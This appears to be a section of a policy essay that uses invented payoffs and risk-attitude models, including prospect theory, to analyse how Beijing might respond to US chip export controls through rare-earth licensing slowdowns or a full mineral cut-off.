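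American chip controls are especially hard to bargain away because Washington mainly wants China to have fewer advanced chips, so there is no simple concession Beijing could make to end them. In an interview published as EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), Drezner used them as an example of sanctions with no real demand attached, like the Western limits on technology exports to the Soviet Union. But Washington can loosen the controls in part by permitting an older chip, delaying a rule or approving some licences. Chinese pressure is more likely to win concessions of that size than to end the controls, which fits what it won in 2025.

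For a cautious government, both open threats and quiet licensing slowdowns have drawbacks. A clear threat gives the target a chance to concede, but if the target refuses, the government must act or look weak. A quiet slowdown avoids this problem, but American officials may not know what would end it, or even that it is deliberate. Threats also give buyers time to prepare. Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese companies stockpiled American technology before controls took effect, and that China's first gallium and germanium licences led foreign buyers to build up stocks too.

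### A worked example

Suppose Washington has just tightened its chip controls, and officials in Beijing are considering three responses. They score China's overall position on a scale where 100 is its position before the tightening. All the numbers are invented.

- **Holding back** leaves China at 96 for certain.
- **A limited licensing slowdown** has a 40% chance of winning concessions that take China to 102, and a 60% chance of failing and leaving it at 94.
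- **A full cut-off of minerals** has a 70% chance of making Washington give way, which takes China to 110. It has a 30% chance of starting a trade war that leaves China at 70.

The averages are 96, 97.2 and 98, so a risk-neutral government, which looks only at averages, chooses the cut-off.

To give bad outcomes more weight, as a risk-averse government would, let an outcome of x have a utility of −1/x. Losing ten points then hurts about 2.6 times as much when China starts at 70 as when it starts at 110. The certain equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed score that the government would consider equally good. With this utility, it is

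certain equivalent = 1 ÷ (p₁/x₁ + p₂/x₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of the two outcomes. For the cut-off, this gives 1 ÷ (0.7/110 + 0.3/70), or 93.9. The slowdown is worth 97.0 and holding back is still worth 96. The risk-averse government chooses the slowdown.

That choice looks similar to China's behaviour in 2026, when it kept its mineral ban suspended but allowed yttrium exports only in small, irregular batches. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much of the delay in shipments was deliberate.

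### Adding the danger of a decisive American lead

Suppose there is also a 20% chance that an unchecked American lead in AI leaves China at 50. Only a successful cut-off removes this danger, perhaps because Washington agrees to share computing power or slow down.

Holding back now has an 80% chance of leaving China at 96 and a 20% chance of leaving it at 50, which is worth 81.1. The slowdown is worth 81.7. The cut-off leaves China at 110 (70% chance), 70 (24%) or 50 (6%), which is worth 91.0. The same risk-averse government now chooses the cut-off, the most aggressive option, because it reduces the chance of the worst outcome from 20% to 6%.

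| Certain equivalent | Holding back | Slowdown | Full cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger from the American lead | 96 | 97.0 | 93.9 |
| 20% danger, which a successful cut-off removes | 81.1 | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| 20% danger, which no response removes | 81.1 | 81.7 | 79.9 |

The best option switches from the slowdown to the cut-off when the danger reaches about 4.3%, but the last row shows that danger alone is not enough. If Washington would keep its lead even after making concessions on minerals or chips, the cut-off adds the risk of a trade war without reducing the risk from AI, so the slowdown remains best.

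A risk-averse government has reason to hold back only while waiting looks safe or coercion cannot change the US lead. If it believes the lead is dangerous and thinks coercion can stop it, it has a strong reason to act.

In this example, a cut-off would be the best choice if its success reduced the danger from 20% to about 16% or less. In 2025, Beijing used its rare-earth rule to get the affiliates rule suspended but got no relief from the main chip controls, which suggests that even this reduction might be difficult. However, Rhodium Group's estimates imply that the American computing advantage would be much smaller if Washington left rented chips available. Chinese officials who thought computing power would decide the contest might consider that access worth a large risk.

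### When a sure loss encourages a gamble

The example assumes that Beijing judges outcomes by China's final position. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) found that people often judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and take more risks when they expect to lose.

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked 95 people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds, roughly a family's monthly income, and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. The gamble had a higher average payoff, but 80% took the certain gain. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble was worse on average. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they added that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size.

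The invented payoffs can show what this might mean for Beijing. In this example, a gain is worth its square root and a loss is worth minus twice its square root, and the danger from AI is left out. If leaders have grown used to the new chip controls and treat 96 as normal, holding back scores 0, the slowdown −0.7 and the cut-off −0.4, so they hold back. If they instead measure against the 110 China might have reached with better access to chips, every outcome except a successful cut-off is a loss. Holding back then scores −7.5, the slowdown −7.1 and the cut-off −3.8, so they choose the cut-off.

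How leaders view the controls could therefore matter as much as how cautious they are. Leaders who see each new American rule as a further loss from the position they deserve may gamble to recover it, while those who accept the existing controls as normal have more to lose from a trade war.

Another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments suggests the opposite. They described an insurance policy that cost half the normal price but had only a 50% chance of covering any damage. According to the standard theory, a risk-averse person who was only just willing to buy full insurance should have welcomed this policy, but 80% of 95 Stanford students turned it down. People seem willing to pay much more to eliminate a danger than to reduce it. A cut-off with a 70% chance of success is also partial insurance, so leaders who think like those students might like it less than the calculation suggests.

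All of this is weak evidence about the Chinese government. The participants were students and university staff making hypothetical choices with known probabilities. Xi and his colleagues decide as a group, with advisers and time to think, and nobody can tell them the probability of a decisive American lead.

### How Washington might reply

The example treats American retaliation as a single bad outcome of 70, but Washington could make a failed cut-off worse for China. It threatened a 100% tariff in 2025 and could require licences for many more kinds of chip. If failure left China at 50, as badly off as under a decisive American lead, the cut-off would be worth 80.9. The slowdown would again be slightly better, even with the 20% danger. The cut-off would also lose its advantage if its chance of success fell from 70% to below about 50%.

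Washington could restrict AI models as well as chips. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Chinese companies already have little legal access to such models, but a similar order could make it harder for them to learn from the models through distillation. It would also hurt American companies and their customers in allied countries, which gives Washington a reason to hesitate.

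Holding back also carries risk, because it can make Beijing's threats look empty. Walentek and colleagues cite earlier research that a record of unfulfilled threats makes later sanctions less likely to succeed. Suppose restraint carries a 25% chance of a further restriction that leaves China at 90. The certain equivalent of restraint then falls from 96 to 94.4, which is still slightly above the cut-off's 93.9 when the American lead poses no special danger. Restraint would have to damage Beijing's credibility more than this example assumes to justify a full cut-off.

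### Waiting while the leverage declines

The example also treats the decision as final, although a government that waits can still act later. Suppose Beijing could use the slowdown for now, learn in time whether the American lead was dangerous, and try the cut-off only if it was. With the same 20% danger, this plan is worth 93.3, compared with 91.0 for an immediate cut-off. A cautious government that takes the danger seriously may therefore have good reason to wait.

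The plan depends on China keeping its leverage. If the chance that a later cut-off would succeed fell from 70% to below about 57%, acting immediately would be better. If new suppliers reduced that chance by ten percentage points a year, Beijing could wait a little over a year. The warning would also have to come months ahead, because a mineral shortage takes that long to affect chipmakers.

In November Trump claimed that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs before the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. Company plans suggest that it will take much longer to get enough yttrium and other heavy rare earths. Beijing can also slow its competitors. In December 2023 it banned exports of machinery for making rare-earth magnets, according to Carnegie Endowment.

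Meanwhile, China is trying to reduce its own dependence. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China's priority was to wean itself off the United States within two to three years, The Business Times reports. Waiting will improve China's position if it achieves this before the United States replaces Chinese minerals, but if the United States replaces them first, Beijing will lose its main source of pressure while still needing foreign chips.

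Declining leverage would give Beijing more reason to trade that leverage for something, but it would not automatically favour using the minerals soon. Without the danger from AI, the cut-off in the example is a poor choice even at full strength. Beijing also had opportunities to seek a trade. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that Xi was expected to meet Trump again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, before the truce expired in January.

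### Divided governments

A Chinese threat can work only if it persuades someone with the power to grant what China demands. Trump could tell his officials to relax the November chip rule, but Congress could then write a similar restriction into law. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A mineral shortage might therefore persuade the president without changing the policy for long.

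Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, and Chen Hong of East China Normal University both thought American domestic politics had driven the rule. Doshi linked it to the controversy over Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen blamed political pressure and "departmental power struggles". If they are right, the officials behind the rule may not have thought much about China's reaction. Beijing might then do better to help the officials who favour chip sales than to punish the United States as a whole, since retaliation could strengthen the hawks.

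Officials within the Chinese government also have competing interests. If MOFCOM restricted minerals, it could gain a stronger position in trade talks, but Alibaba and DeepSeek could lose access to rented chips if Washington cut it off in reply. An average for China as a whole hides that conflict. Officials who speak for exporters, chipmakers and AI developers would put different numbers in the example, and the public does not know whose numbers Xi sees.

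### Misjudging the danger

The 4.3% threshold is more useful as a warning than as an estimate. In the example, the best response changes from a quiet slowdown to a full cut-off when the chance of a decisive American lead rises from 2% to 6%, a difference no intelligence service could reliably detect. Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, so one alarming report about an American breakthrough could strongly influence even officials who had been patient for years.

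Both governments also have reason to exaggerate. MOFCOM wants Washington to believe that it will retaliate, and Trump wants Beijing to believe that its minerals will soon be useless. Drezner's review of the theory lists such hidden information among the main reasons governments impose sanctions that leave both sides worse off. If each side discounts the other's statements, it may mistake a serious warning for another bluff.

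Quiet measures are also easy to misread. American officials could mistake an ordinary backlog of licences for retaliation and respond to it, or they could miss a deliberate slowdown. Beijing could likewise misread delays at BIS, which approves licences case by case too and might be slow for reasons unrelated to China policy.
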